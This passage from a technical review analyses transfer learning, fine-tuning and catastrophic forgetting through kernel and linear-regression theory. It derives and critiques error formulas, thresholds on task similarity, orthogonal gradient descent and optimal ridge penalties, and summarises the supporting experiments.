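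$$\Big[\frac{1}{n_T}\sum_i \min\{\hat\lambda_i,\, \varrho^2\}\Big]^{1/2} \le \frac{\varrho^2\, C^2}{2e\tau},$$

where $C$ is the RKHS norm of the residual and $\tau^2$ bounds the noise variance. This value sets the latest permitted stopping time, which is later when $\varrho$ is smaller. Up to that time, bias and noise together are at most a constant divided by the total training time, while the limit on kernel drift grows. The rule stops where the sum of these two limits is smallest.

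If the eigenvalues fall as $j^{-\beta}$, the left side is about $\varrho^{1-1/\beta}/\sqrt{n_T}$. Setting it equal to $\varrho^2$, with constants ignored, gives $\varrho^2 = n_T^{-\beta/(\beta+1)}$, which is also the order of the error. This is the general kernel rate with $s = 1$. The main theorem assumes no particular decay and gives $n_T^{-1/2}$, which matches this rate at $\beta = 1$. In both results, the residual affects the constant through $C$ but not the exponent, so the theory can show an advantage for a smaller residual but not for a smoother one.

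How many of the assumptions could a real pretrained model meet?

| Assumption | Could a real model meet it? |
|---|---|
| Inputs and labels are bounded | Yes |
| Label noise has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's | Yes, if labels are bounded |
| The start's summed squared error grows no faster than $n_T$ | Yes, if its outputs are bounded |
| The limiting kernel matrix is invertible | Probably, if no inputs repeat |
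| The slope of the activation function changes gradually | Yes for GELU, no for ReLU |
| Pretraining began from Gaussian weights | Approximately |
| The residual is a combination of kernel functions centred on the target inputs | Doubtful |

The last assumption is easy to satisfy at the target inputs, because a function in the RKHS can match any values there when the kernel matrix is invertible. But its norm $C$ may then grow with $n_T$, and the stated rate requires $C$ to stay bounded. Chen and colleagues prove that the random initial function of a ReLU network has an infinite RKHS norm when $d \ge 2$. Kernel-regime pretraining only adds functions of finite norm, so the residual also has an infinite norm whenever the target's norm is finite. This does not contradict Sun and Raskutti's result, which excludes ReLU, but they assume that the residual has a finite norm without proving that it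 does for other activations. The same concern applies to their second theorem, which gives the $n_T^{-1/2}$ rate for a pretrained network with a new, randomly initialized output layer.

The first step of the proof is a bigger problem. A network can stay that close to its random start during pretraining only in the kernel regime, where it learns essentially no features. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that networks learn many useful features during pretraining and refine them during fine-tuning. Its experiments on image and arithmetic tasks show that the scale of the original random weights affects error after fine-tuning.

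Linearisation could still hold around pretrained weights that are far from random. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* argues that a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights keeps fine-tuning in the linearised regime. The argument is only about how far the weights move during fine-tuning. If linearisation does hold there, the relevant spectrum is that of the pretrained model's kernel.

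Sun and Raskutti measured this spectrum for GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, using 100 examples from each of six tasks. For the three classification tasks, the estimated $\beta$ was 1.24 for Amazon reviews, 1.10 for detecting paraphrases (MRPC) and 1.02 for textual entailment (RTE). Accuracy after fine-tuning followed the same order, and the three regression tasks also matched their predicted order. But the predicted error rates are very similar, $n_T^{-0.55}$ for reviews and $n_T^{-0.50}$ for entailment. With equal constants, the error at 1,000 examples would be only 1.4 times as large for entailment as for reviews. The model came close to its best accuracy on reviews with fewer than 500 examples but learned entailment much more slowly, so the size or smoothness of the residual probably matters too. Six tasks with three training runs each are also limited evidence for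 a ranking.

### Kernel rates for networks trained by gradient descent

For a zero start, the theory now applies to standard deep networks of finite width. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single fully connected network with smooth activations such as tanh achieves the minimax kernel rate when trained by gradient descent or stochastic gradient descent. Its error falls as $n_T^{-s\beta/(s\beta+1)}$ up to logarithmic factors, provided that $s + 1/\beta > 1$. Earlier results of this kind for smooth activations applied to shallow networks or to combinations of many deep ones.

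The proof compares the trained network with its linearisation, the linearisation with regression using the finite network's kernel, and that regression with its infinite-width version. For gradient descent with step size $\eta$ and $k$ steps, the mean squared difference between the trained network and infinite-width kernel regression is at most of order

$$\frac{A^L\, d\,(\eta k)^4}{m},$$

up to logarithms, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers and $A$ depends on the activation function. Training for longer therefore requires a wider network. Since smoother functions need less training, they also need less width. With $\beta = 2$ and $n_T = 1000$, the theorem requires a width of about $10^{10}$ for $s = 1$ and $1.6 \times 10^7$ for $s = 2$, each multiplied by $A^L d$. For stochastic gradient descent, the first figure rises to $10^{12}$.

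These widths are polynomial in the sample size but still far larger than those used in practice. The width actually needed may be much smaller. Zhou and colleagues trained networks of width 64 to 512 on a simple function of five variables, and the wider networks followed the kernel predictions more closely in both training path and test error.

The theorem does not yet cover fine-tuning. It assumes that hidden units come in pairs with equal weights and opposite output signs, so that the initial output is exactly zero, and that only the hidden layers are trained. The random-start result shows that the zero output can affect the rate, although that result concerns ReLU networks. The theorem does cover one form of transfer, in which we freeze a bounded pretrained function, add a new network with zero initial output, and train the new network on the residual. After the labels are rescaled to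 the required range, the theorem applies with $s$ equal to the smoothness of the residual. Extending it to trainable pretrained weights would require control of the kernel at those weights, and that kernel may differ greatly from the random-network kernel in the proof.

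## Average error on a second task and when transfer does harm

A formula for the average error can show that pretraining does harm, which an upper bound cannot. Karakida and Akaho derived such a formula for a wide network trained in the kernel regime, first on a source task and then on a target task, fitting the labels exactly each time. The inputs for both tasks come from the same distribution, and most of the results assume noiseless labels.

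### The learning curve for one task

Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, derived the single-task formula on which the analysis builds. Let $\phi_i$ be the eigenfunctions of the kernel, scaled to a mean square of 1, and let $\lambda_i$ be its eigenvalues. Write the function to be learned as $\sum_i w_i\sqrt{\lambda_i}\,\phi_i(x)$. If a model starts from zero and fits $n$ examples exactly, its average excess risk is close to

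$$E = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_i \lambda_i w_i^2 q_i^2 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\tau^2, \qquad q_i = \frac{\kappa}{\kappa + n\lambda_i}.$$

The number $q_i$ is the average fraction of the $i$-th component that training leaves unlearned. It is small when the eigenvalue is large, so the model learns those components first. The constant $\kappa$ is set so that the learned fractions add up to the number of examples, $\sum_i (1-q_i) = n$.

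The last constant, $\gamma = \frac1n\sum_i(1-q_i)^2$, lies between 0 and 1 and measures a side effect of fitting the labels exactly. The components that the model has not learned still contribute to the training labels, and the model fits these contributions as if they were noise. When the labels are noiseless, the resulting random errors make up a share $\gamma$ of the total error, and the unlearned components make up the rest.

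If $p$ eigenvalues equal 1 and the rest are zero, then $q_i = 1-n/p$ and $\gamma = n/p$, which gives the equal-eigenvalue formula from the first section. If the eigenvalues fall as $j^{-\beta}$, replacing the sums with integrals gives $\gamma = 1 - 1/\beta$ for any large sample. For example, $\beta = 2$ gives $\gamma = 1/2$, so half of the error is random.

Bordelon and colleagues derived the formula both by the replica method and by approximating the effect of one extra example. Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024), in *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, later proved it, with explicit bounds on the approximation error, for kernels that meet certain conditions on their spectrum and features. They also compared the formula with the measured error of NTK regression on up to 20,000 MNIST images and found excellent agreement.

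### From one task to two

Karakida and Akaho draw the source and target functions at random. For each component $i$, the coefficients $w_{S,i}$ and $w_{T,i}$ are Gaussian with mean zero, variance $\lambda_i$ and correlation $\rho$. Every component has the same $\rho$, so the functions are identical if $\rho = 1$ and unrelated if $\rho = 0$. The two functions have the same expected size.

Fine-tuning is kernel regression on the residual, so once source training is over, the single-task formula applies to the second stage with $w_i$ replaced by the residual's coefficients $w_{T,i} - \hat w_{S,i}$. Here $\hat w_{S,i}$ are the coefficients that source training produced. The last step is to average the squared residual over the possible source samples.

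The single-task formula gives only one weighted sum of squared errors, so Karakida and Akaho repeat the replica calculation with an extra term in the exponent inside $Z$. Up to a constant factor, this term is $J\sum_i a_i(\hat w_{S,i}-u_i)^2$, where $a_i$ and $u_i$ are arbitrary constants. Besides making the usual replica assumptions, they treat the prediction errors as Gaussian and evaluate the remaining integral at the point that dominates it for a large sample. The derivative of the result with respect to $J$ at $J = 0$ gives the average they need.

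On average, source training learns the coefficient $(1-q_{S,i})\,w_{S,i}$. For a typical source function, the random error around this average has variance $\lambda_i q_{S,i}^2\,\gamma_S/(1-\gamma_S)$. The subscripts $S$ and $T$ mark constants computed with $n_S$ and $n_T$ examples.

Substituting this into the second stage gives the main theorem. For noiseless labels, the average target error after both stages is

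$$E_{S\to T}(\rho) = \sum_i \Big[\,2(1-\rho)(1-q_{S,i}) + \frac{q_{S,i}^2}{1-\gamma_S}\Big]\,E_{T,i}, \qquad E_{T,i} = \frac{\lambda_i^2\, q_{T,i}^2}{1-\gamma_T}.$$

$E_{T,i}$ is the $i$-th component's share of the error $E_T$ after training on the target data alone. The bracket is the factor by which pretraining multiplies that share. It equals the residual's average squared coefficient divided by the target function's. The first term in the bracket comes from the difference between the source and target functions, to the extent that source training learned the source function. The second comes from incomplete source training and its random errors.

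Shabanzadeh and colleagues proved an approximation for two-stage ridge regression, with explicit bounds on its error. It supports Karakida and Akaho's formula, since the two agree term by term when the input distributions are the same and both penalties tend to zero. The theorem requires positive penalties and features that concentrate roughly as Gaussian ones do, so it does not cover every kernel or the exact-fit case of zero penalties.

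### The threshold at one half

With ample source data, pretraining recovers the source function almost perfectly, and the residual's coefficients are $w_{T,i} - w_{S,i}$. Their average square is

$$\mathbb{E}\,(w_{T,i}-w_{S,i})^2 = \lambda_i + \lambda_i - 2\rho\lambda_i = 2(1-\rho)\,\lambda_i .$$

Training on the target data alone has to learn coefficients with an average square of $\lambda_i$. The error is proportional to the squared coefficients, so in every component pretraining multiplies it by the same factor:

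$$\frac{E_{S\to T}(\rho)}{E_T} \to 2(1-\rho) \qquad \text{when } n_S \gg n_T .$$

Pretraining helps if $\rho$ is above 1/2 and does harm if it is below. At $\rho = 0.9$ the factor is 0.2, so pretraining removes 80% of the error. At $\rho = 0.3$ the factor is 1.4, and the error is 40% higher than without pretraining, even though the two functions are positively correlated. An unrelated source function doubles the error. (One later sentence in the paper states the condition for positive transfer as $\rho < 1/2$, but this contradicts the paper's own equation for the limit.)

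This threshold is a form of the distance condition from the section on upper bounds, where pretraining without source noise helped when $\|\theta_T-\theta_S\|^2 < \|\theta_T\|^2$. For vectors of equal length, the left side is $2(1-\rho)\|\theta_T\|^2$, so the condition becomes $\rho > 1/2$. *Source-Optimal Training is Transfer-Suboptimal* (Hedges, 2025) derives the same condition for Gaussian inputs with equal eigenvalues and concludes that if transfer helps with 10 target examples, it also helps with 10,000. Karakida and Akaho's theorem agrees in this special case.

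Unequal eigenvalues change this. For eigenvalues that fall as $j^{-2}$, replacing the sums in the theorem with integrals gives a closed form that the paper does not include:

$$\frac{E_{S\to T}(\rho)}{E_T} = 2(1-\rho)\Big[1-\frac{1}{(1+r)^2}\Big] + \frac{2}{(1+r)^3}, \qquad r = \frac{n_S}{n_T}.$$

| $n_S/n_T$ | $\rho = 1$ | $\rho = 0.9$ | $\rho = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.50 | 1.54 | 1.75 |
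| 0.25 | 1.02 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.20 | 1.39 |

Suppose a model pretrains on 1,000 examples of the target function itself. With 1,000 target examples, pretraining cuts the error to a quarter, but with 10,000 it raises the error by half. Hedges's conclusion about target sample size therefore depends on the eigenvalues being equal.

If the functions are too dissimilar, no choice of sample sizes helps. Karakida and Akaho treat the bracket as a quadratic in $q_{S,i}$ and find that its smallest possible value exceeds 1 whenever

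$$\rho < \frac{\sqrt{\gamma_S}}{1+\sqrt{\gamma_S}} .$$

For the $j^{-2}$ spectrum, the right side is 0.41. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because with ample source data, harm already begins just below 0.5.

A single $\rho$ can mislead because two real tasks rarely have the same similarity in every component. Suppose the source and target agree in the components with large eigenvalues and are unrelated in the others. Their overall correlation may be high, but a moderate target sample would be enough to learn the large components without transfer. Most of the remaining error then lies in the unrelated components, where starting from a well-trained source model doubles the error. The general formula in the paper's appendix covers such cases because it applies to any fixed pair of functions.

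### Scaling the source function down

The harm below the threshold comes from using the source function at full strength. A short calculation, which is not in Karakida and Akaho's paper, shows this. Let fine-tuning start from $c$ times the source function, again with ample source data. The average squared coefficient of the residual is now

$$\mathbb{E}\,(w_{T,i} - c\,w_{S,i})^2 = (1 - 2c\rho + c^2)\,\lambda_i .$$

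The factor in front of $\lambda_i$ is smallest at $c = \rho$, where it equals $1-\rho^2$. This is at most 1, so at this scale even a barely related source function does no harm on average.

| $\rho$ | Full strength, $2(1-\rho)$ | Scaled by $\rho$, $1-\rho^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Scaling hardly matters for very similar tasks, but at $\rho = 0.3$ it turns a 40% increase in error into a 9% decrease. For positive $\rho$, any $c$ between 0 and $2\rho$ gives a factor below 1, so the scale need not be exact. Full strength, $c = 1$, lies in that range only if $\rho > 1/2$. In practice $\rho$ is unknown, so a developer would have to choose $c$ by cross-validation on the target data. This should take few examples if the similarity is about the same in every component.

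Weakening the ridge penalty towards the source weights does not have the same effect, because the weights keep their source values in directions that the target data do not cover. *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models* (2026) finds that poor pretrained models can leave the error above that of the smallest-norm exact fit to the target data, even as the penalty strength goes to zero.

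Hedges makes the same point about scale and applies it to source training. The best start is $\rho$ times the true source coefficients, where $\rho$ is the inner product of the source and target coefficient vectors divided by the squared length of the source vector, so it can exceed 1. When $\rho$ is between 0 and 1, a model trained only for the source task has coefficients that are too large, and a stronger ridge penalty on the source task shrinks them. For equal eigenvalues, Hedges proves that the best source penalty for transfer is stronger than the best penalty for the source task if $0 < \rho < 1$, and weaker if $\rho > 1$. In simulations with 500 weights, 250 source examples and 50 target examples, the best penalty for transfer was about 1.6 times the best penalty for the source task at $\rho = 0.8$, and about 0.7 times at $\rho = 1.2$.

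Hedges also trained small neural networks with different amounts of weight decay, which penalises large weights, and then fine-tuned them. On MNIST, with some digits as source classes and the rest as target classes, source accuracy peaked at a weight decay of about $10^{-5}$ and target accuracy at about $10^{-2}$. On CIFAR-10 the two values were $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-2}$. As predicted, the target task favoured more weight decay than the source task, but $10^{-2}$ was the largest value tried, so the best value for the target may be higher. Weight decay also affects which features a network learns, so these results can't confirm that scale is the reason.

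### Two samples of the same function

Karakida and Akaho show that even when the source and target functions are identical, whether pretraining helps depends on the relative sizes of the two samples. At $\rho = 1$ the bracket in the theorem reduces to $q_{S,i}^2/(1-\gamma_S)$.

With equal sample sizes, pretraining always helps. It also beats training two models separately, one on each sample, and averaging them. The average has error $(1-\gamma/2)E_T$, because averaging halves the random errors but doesn't reduce the errors from unlearned components, which are the same in both models. Sequential training does better because the model learns from the second sample part of what it didn't learn from the first. With the $j^{-2}$ spectrum, averaging reduces the error by 25% and sequential training by 75%.

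When the source sample is much smaller than the target sample, pretraining does harm:

$$\frac{E_{S\to T}(1)}{E_T} \to \frac{1}{1-\gamma_S} > 1 \qquad \text{when } n_T \gg n_S .$$

With a small source sample, the model learns only the components with large eigenvalues, which it would have learned from the target sample anyway. It learns almost nothing about the other components, but fitting the source sample exactly introduces random errors in them. Fine-tuning leaves many of these errors in place because they lie where even the large target sample has little influence. For a spectrum $j^{-\beta}$, the ratio of the error with pretraining to the error without it approaches $\beta$, so pretraining doubles the error in the limit when $\beta = 2$. Both errors still fall to zero as $n_T$ grows.

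Swapping the two samples doesn't change the formula for $\rho = 1$. A small second sample therefore harms a good source model in the same way, multiplying its error by $1/(1-\gamma_T)$. Karakida and Akaho call this self-knowledge forgetting. For example, a model trained on 10,000 noiseless examples and then on 100 more examples of the same function ends up much better than a model trained on the 100 alone, but worse than if it had skipped the second stage.

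A small second sample can do harm because the second stage fits its labels exactly without access to the first sample. For the $j^{-2}$ spectrum, the formula gives sequential training exactly twice the error of training on both samples at once, whatever their sizes. The second stage therefore helps only if pooling the two samples would at least halve the first stage's error, which requires a second sample about 26% as large as the first. A well-chosen ridge penalty centred on the source weights would avoid this harm, since a very strong penalty leaves the source model unchanged.

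Neural networks show a similar effect, but it probably has a different cause. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019) reports that networks trained to convergence on half of a dataset and then on all of it predicted new data worse than networks trained on all of it from a random start. The gap was larger when the first portion was smaller. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) also reports lower test accuracy after a smaller initial dataset, although the networks still fitted their training data almost perfectly. In the kernel regime, this procedure should do no harm, because the second stage includes all the examples from the first, so gradient descent ends at the same exact fit with or without the first stage. The harm to real networks must then come from something a fixed kernel leaves out, such as changes to the features. Consistent with this, warm starts did not significantly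 harm logistic regression, which has fixed features.

### Label noise

As in linear regression, noise in the target labels adds the same error with and without pretraining, while noise in the source labels means the tasks must be more similar for pretraining to help. Noise can also make the error rise and fall several times as the number of samples grows. In one of Karakida and Akaho's examples, with 100-dimensional inputs and identical source and target functions, the theoretical error fell steadily as either sample size grew when the labels were noiseless, but a noise variance of only $10^{-5}$ produced several peaks.

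### Error on the source task after fine-tuning

Karakida and Akaho also derive the average error of the fine-tuned model on the source task:

$$E^{\text{back}}_{S\to T}(\rho) = \sum_i \Big[2(1-\rho)\,(1+F_i)\,\lambda_i^2 + \frac{q_{S,i}^2}{1-\gamma_S}\,E_{T,i}\Big],$$

$$F_i = q_{T,i}\,(q_{S,i}-2) + \frac{q_{T,i}^2\,(1-q_{S,i})}{1-\gamma_T}.$$

As both samples grow, $q_{S,i}$ and $q_{T,i}$ tend to zero, and so do $F_i$ and the second term, so the error tends to $2(1-\rho)\sum_i\lambda_i^2$. (The paper's text omits the factor of 2, which its theorem includes.) The sum $\sum_i\lambda_i^2$ is the mean square of the source function, so at $\rho = 0.99$ the error approaches 2% of this mean square. If the source model's error was 0.1% of the mean square before fine-tuning, it has risen twentyfold.

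With enough data, forgetting occurs at any similarity below 1, while transfer to the target task is still strongly positive. Karakida and Akaho call this forgetting catastrophic, but in their setting no method could avoid it, because both tasks use the same inputs and the same network output, and a function can't have two different values at the same input. A model that learned the target function perfectly would have exactly this error on the source task. If each task had its own output, an infinitely wide network in the kernel regime would show no transfer or forgetting, because training one output leaves the others unchanged.

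### Several equal samples in turn

The last theorem covers a sequence of tasks that share one function and one input distribution, each with $n$ new examples. Let $v$ be the vector with entries $\lambda_i q_i^2$. With noiseless labels, the error after $k+1$ stages is

$$E_{k+1} = \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; v^\top Q^{\,k-1} v, \qquad Q = \mathrm{diag}(q_i^2) + \frac{n}{(1-\gamma)\,\kappa^2}\; v v^\top .$$

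The matrix $Q$ converts the average squared coefficients of the residual before a stage into those after it. Its diagonal part scales each component down to the fraction that the stage leaves unlearned, and its second part adds the random errors from the exact fit. Row $i$ sums to $q_i$, which is at most 1, so no eigenvalue of $Q$ exceeds 1 and the error never rises from one stage to the next. If every $\lambda_i$ is positive, the error falls at every stage. Label noise adds a term that settles at a positive constant, so further stages cannot remove its effect completely.

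Karakida and Akaho tested these predictions on networks outside the kernel regime. They split MNIST and CIFAR-10 into separate samples and trained on one sample after another, using a fully connected network with four hidden layers for MNIST and ResNet-18, a convolutional network, for CIFAR-10. They trained both networks by stochastic gradient descent on a classification loss until the networks fitted every sample. With 500 examples per stage, the test error fell at each stage, though more slowly when some labels were randomly wrong. When the first stage had 10,000 examples and the later ones far fewer, the error no longer fell steadily. The same happened in kernel regression, where small samples after a large first one raised the error for several stages, and the error improved again only after many more stages. All the tests on real images used the same labelling rule throughout, so they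 support the predictions about sample size but do not test the threshold at $\rho = 1/2$.

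## Longer sequences of tasks and forgetting

Karakida and Akaho's sequences of equally sized samples kept the function and the input distribution fixed. In continual learning more generally, a model trains on one task after another without access to earlier data, and the function and the input distribution can both change between tasks. Each stage is still a fine-tuning step, so the fixed-kernel formulas apply to each one, but they must now include the damage that later stages do to earlier predictions.

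### How later corrections change earlier predictions

Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, apply the formula for kernel regression on the residual once per task:

$$f_t(x) = f_{t-1}(x) + K(x,X_t)\big(K(X_t,X_t)+\mu I\big)^{-1} r_t, \qquad r_t = y_t - f_{t-1}(X_t),$$

where $X_t$ and $y_t$ are the inputs and labels of task $t$ and $\mu$ is the strength of a ridge penalty centred on the previous weights. After $T$ tasks, the model is the starting function plus $T$ kernel corrections. Replacing $x$ with the inputs of an earlier task $s$ gives the shift that each correction causes there.

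Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, separate this shift into factors. The total change in the predictions on task $s$ is

$$\sum_{t=s+1}^{T} U_s D_s\, O_{st}\, M_t\, r_t, \qquad O_{st} = V_s^\top V_t .$$

The columns of $V_t$ are orthonormal directions in weight space that span the network's gradients at the inputs of task $t$. $M_t r_t$ is how far training on task $t$ moves the weights along each of these directions, and $U_s D_s$ converts movement along the directions of task $s$ into changes in the predictions on task $s$. $O_{st}$ is the NTK overlap matrix. Its singular values are the cosines of the principal angles between the spans for tasks $s$ and $t$, so a shared direction contributes a 1 and a direction orthogonal to the other span contributes a 0.

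Doan and colleagues measure forgetting by the squared length of the total shift, and bound it by a sum of one squared term per later task. This bound does not hold in general. If two later tasks each raise a prediction by 1, the total shift is 2 and its square is 4, but the separate squares add up to only 2. Multiplying the sum by the number of later tasks gives a valid bound, but a very loose one, because real shifts can cancel. If 20 later tasks each move a prediction by 1, up or down at random, the squared total shift is 20 on average, while the bound is 400.

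### Orthogonal gradient descent

Orthogonal gradient descent aims to prevent these shifts by removing the overlap. It stores the network's gradients at examples from earlier tasks and removes any component along those gradients from each new update. With a fixed kernel, a prediction changes by the inner product of its gradient and the change in the weights, and this product is now zero for the stored examples. Bennani and colleagues prove that predictions at these examples therefore stay the same through any number of later tasks, but their theorem doesn't cover other examples.

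They also bound the error on new data. For a kernel with $K(x,x)\le 1$, the complexity part of the bound is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{\frac{r_t^\top (K_t+\mu I)^{-1} r_t}{n_t}},$$

where $n_t$ is the number of examples in task $t$ and $K_t$ is the kernel matrix of the projected gradients. Each term has the same form as the leading term in the bound for a wide two-layer network. The terms add up because the final function is a sum of corrections, and the Rademacher complexity of a sum of function classes is at most the sum of their complexities. If each task contributes 0.1, the bound reaches 1 after ten tasks and says nothing about a loss that never exceeds 1. It can only grow, so it cannot register a later task that improves the model on an earlier one.

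Bennani and colleagues conclude that orthogonal gradient descent has a tighter bound than ordinary gradient descent, whose bound contains extra terms for forgetting. This does not follow in general, because the projection shrinks the kernel, which increases the norm of any remaining residual. In the extreme case, a new example's gradient lies entirely within the span of the stored gradients, and the model cannot change its prediction on that example.

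Their experiments show how much forgetting depends on keeping the kernel fixed. The table compares average forgetting, in percentage points, when gradients are stored once and when all of them are recomputed after each task.

| Benchmark | Weights per training example | Stored once | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits rotated further for each task | 2 | 17.8 | 8.6 |
| MNIST, pixels shuffled differently for each task | 2 | 9.7 | 6.0 |
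| CIFAR-100, five new classes per task | 28 | 20.9 | 21.6 |
| CUB200, twenty new classes per task | 1,166 | 13.0 | 12.9 |

On the MNIST benchmarks, the stored gradients evidently went out of date. On the other two benchmarks they did not, but accuracy still fell by 13 to 21 points, perhaps because the memory held too few examples. Doan and colleagues use the memory better by storing the leading principal directions of the gradients instead of gradients at random examples. On rotated MNIST, this reduced forgetting from 16.5 points to 11.7, compared with 29.6 for ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Storing 100 directions worked about as well as storing 200 raw gradients.

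### Linear regression as successive projections

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, study tasks with different inputs but one weight vector $\theta^*$ that fits all of them without noise. By the projection identity, an exact fit to task $t$ keeps only the error orthogonal to its inputs, so

$$\hat\theta_t - \theta^* = P_{\perp,t}\cdots P_{\perp,2}\,P_{\perp,1}\,(\hat\theta_0-\theta^*).$$

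A projection never lengthens a vector, so the weights never move further from $\theta^*$. Error on an earlier task can still rise, because a later projection can turn the remaining difference between the weights and $\theta^*$ towards that task's inputs.

Suppose $\theta^* = (1,1)$ and training starts from zero. Task A has the single input $(1,0)$ with label 1, and task B has the single input $(\cos\psi, \sin\psi)$. After task A the weights are $(1,0)$, and the residual on task B is $\sin\psi$. Training on task B adds $\sin\psi\,(\cos\psi,\sin\psi)$ to the weights, which changes the prediction for task A from 1 to $1+\sin\psi\cos\psi$. At 45° the weights become $(1.5, 0.5)$ and the prediction for task A is 1.5. The prediction stays at 1 at 0°, where the two tasks are identical, and at 90°, where task B depends only on the second weight.

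If training alternates between the tasks, the squared error on task A after $n$ visits to each is $(\cos^2\psi)^{2n-1}\sin^2\psi$.

| Angle between inputs | 1 visit to each | 5 visits | 50 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.0075 | 0.0071 | 0.0036 |
| 45° | 0.25 | 0.001 | below $10^{-29}$ |
| 85° | 0.0075 | below $10^{-18}$ | below $10^{-200}$ |

After one visit to each task, forgetting is worst when the angle between the tasks' inputs is intermediate, but after many visits it is worst when the inputs are nearly parallel, because each projection removes so little of the error. Evron and colleagues prove that two tasks cause no forgetting, whatever their labels, exactly when every principal angle between them is 0° or 90°.

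This seems to contradict Doan and colleagues, who conclude that forgetting increases as tasks align. Evron and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a loose upper bound, but in the plane the overlap formula is exact. The overlap is $\cos\psi$, the residual is $\sin\psi$, and the shift is their product. The mistake is to vary the overlap while holding the residual fixed. When one function fits both tasks, bringing the inputs closer also shrinks the residual. When the functions differ, the residual can stay large even at full overlap, and alignment is then the worst case.

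The plane example also shows why bounds that sum over tasks are loose. Each stage moves the weights by $\sin\psi$ times the length of the remaining error. At 5°, these movements add up to 23 over an endless alternation, although the weights end only a distance of 1 from their position after task A. A bound that adds up the movements includes all 23. Bennani and colleagues' bound is likewise larger when training alternates between dissimilar tasks, even though this alternation removes the forgetting here.

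When tasks are not repeated, forgetting can be almost total. An example is a sequence of 91 single-input tasks in the plane, with each input turned 1° from the one before. Each projection removes 0.015% of the error's length, and by the last task the error points along the first task's input. The squared error on the first task is 0.97, whereas training on the last task immediately after the first would have caused no error on the first. Evron and colleagues use a similar construction, with most tasks bunched near the first, to show that even the average error over all tasks can come within order $1/\sqrt k$ of its maximum after $k$ tasks.

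This cannot happen when the tasks repeat. For $T \geq 3$ tasks in a fixed cycle, after more than $T$ full cycles, the worst-case average error after $k$ stages is at most the smaller of $T^2/\sqrt k$ and $T^2(d-r)/(2k)$, where $r$ is the largest number of independent inputs in any task. For tasks in random order, it is at most $9(d-r)/k$ in expectation, if all tasks have the same $r$. With 10 tasks, $d-r=10$ and 10,000 stages, these upper bounds are 0.05 for the cycle and 0.009 for random order. The lower bound for the cycle is only 0.00015, so the true worst case is uncertain by a factor of several hundred.

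### How strong the penalty should be

With no noise and one function for every task, there is no reason to hold training back. Karpel, Moroshko and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, add label noise of variance $\tau^2$ and let the function vary. Each of $T$ tasks has $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, and both numbers grow with $n/d = \alpha \le 1$. Input entries are independent, with mean zero and, for simplicity here, variance 1. The true coefficients of the tasks are independent draws with mean $\bar\theta$ and total variance $v$, summed over coordinates. Training starts from zero, and stage $t$ minimises

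$$\|X_t\theta-y_t\|^2+\nu d\,\|\theta-\hat\theta_{t-1}\|^2 .$$

The measure of error is the squared distance from the final weights to the true coefficients, averaged over all $T$ tasks. Its expected value is

$$a^T\|\bar\theta\|^2+\tau^2 c\,\frac{1-a^T}{1-a}+v\Big[1+(1-2b+a)\frac{1-a^T}{1-a}-\frac{2(1-b^T)}{T}\Big],$$

$$b=\tfrac12(1-\alpha-\nu+s),\qquad a=\tfrac12\Big(1-\alpha+\tfrac{\nu(1+\alpha)+(1-\alpha)^2}{s}\Big),\qquad c=\tfrac12\Big(\tfrac{1+\alpha+\nu}{s}-1\Big),$$

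with $s=\sqrt{\nu^2+2\nu(1+\alpha)+(1-\alpha)^2}$. (The paper's corollary for this case has $2b^T$ where its general theorem gives $b^T$.)

Each stage multiplies the old error by the matrix $\nu d(X_t^\top X_t+\nu d I)^{-1}$. The proof uses the fact that, when this random matrix is large, it acts on average like the number $b$, and its square like the number $a$. So $a^T\|\bar\theta\|^2$ is what remains of the initial error, the $\tau^2$ term is accumulated label noise, and the bracket is the error due to variation between tasks.

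Without a penalty, $a=b=1-\alpha$ and the noise term settles at $\tau^2/(1-\alpha)$, however many tasks follow. With a strong penalty, noise and variation add only about $(\tau^2+(1+\alpha)v)/(2\nu)$ beyond the unavoidable $v$, but the start's error shrinks slowly, as $e^{-2\alpha T/\nu}$. Minimising the sum of the two gives

$$\nu^* \approx \frac{2\alpha T}{\ln\!\Big(\dfrac{4\alpha T\,\|\bar\theta\|^2}{\tau^2+(1+\alpha)v}\Big)} .$$

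Karpel and colleagues prove that the ratio of the best fixed strength to this expression tends to 1 as $T$ grows. The best strength therefore grows as $T/\ln T$. With $\alpha=0.5$, $\|\bar\theta\|^2=\tau^2=1$ and identical tasks, the best strength is about 19 for 100 tasks, with an error of 0.033, and about 132 for 1,000 tasks, with an error of 0.0043. Without a penalty, the error is 2 in both cases.

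They tested the rule on MNIST, with digits 0–4 as one class and 5–9 as the other. Every task used the same 500 training images, with 20% of the labels flipped at random. In some runs the labelling rule also varied between tasks. For a linear model and for a ReLU network with 500 hidden units, the best strength grew roughly as $T/\ln T$. Its absolute value did not match the formula, mostly because pixels are correlated. Transforming the inputs to remove the correlations made the linear model match. Since the images never changed, the experiment tests how well training averages out noisy or varying labels, and is a much weaker test of learning from new kinds of input.

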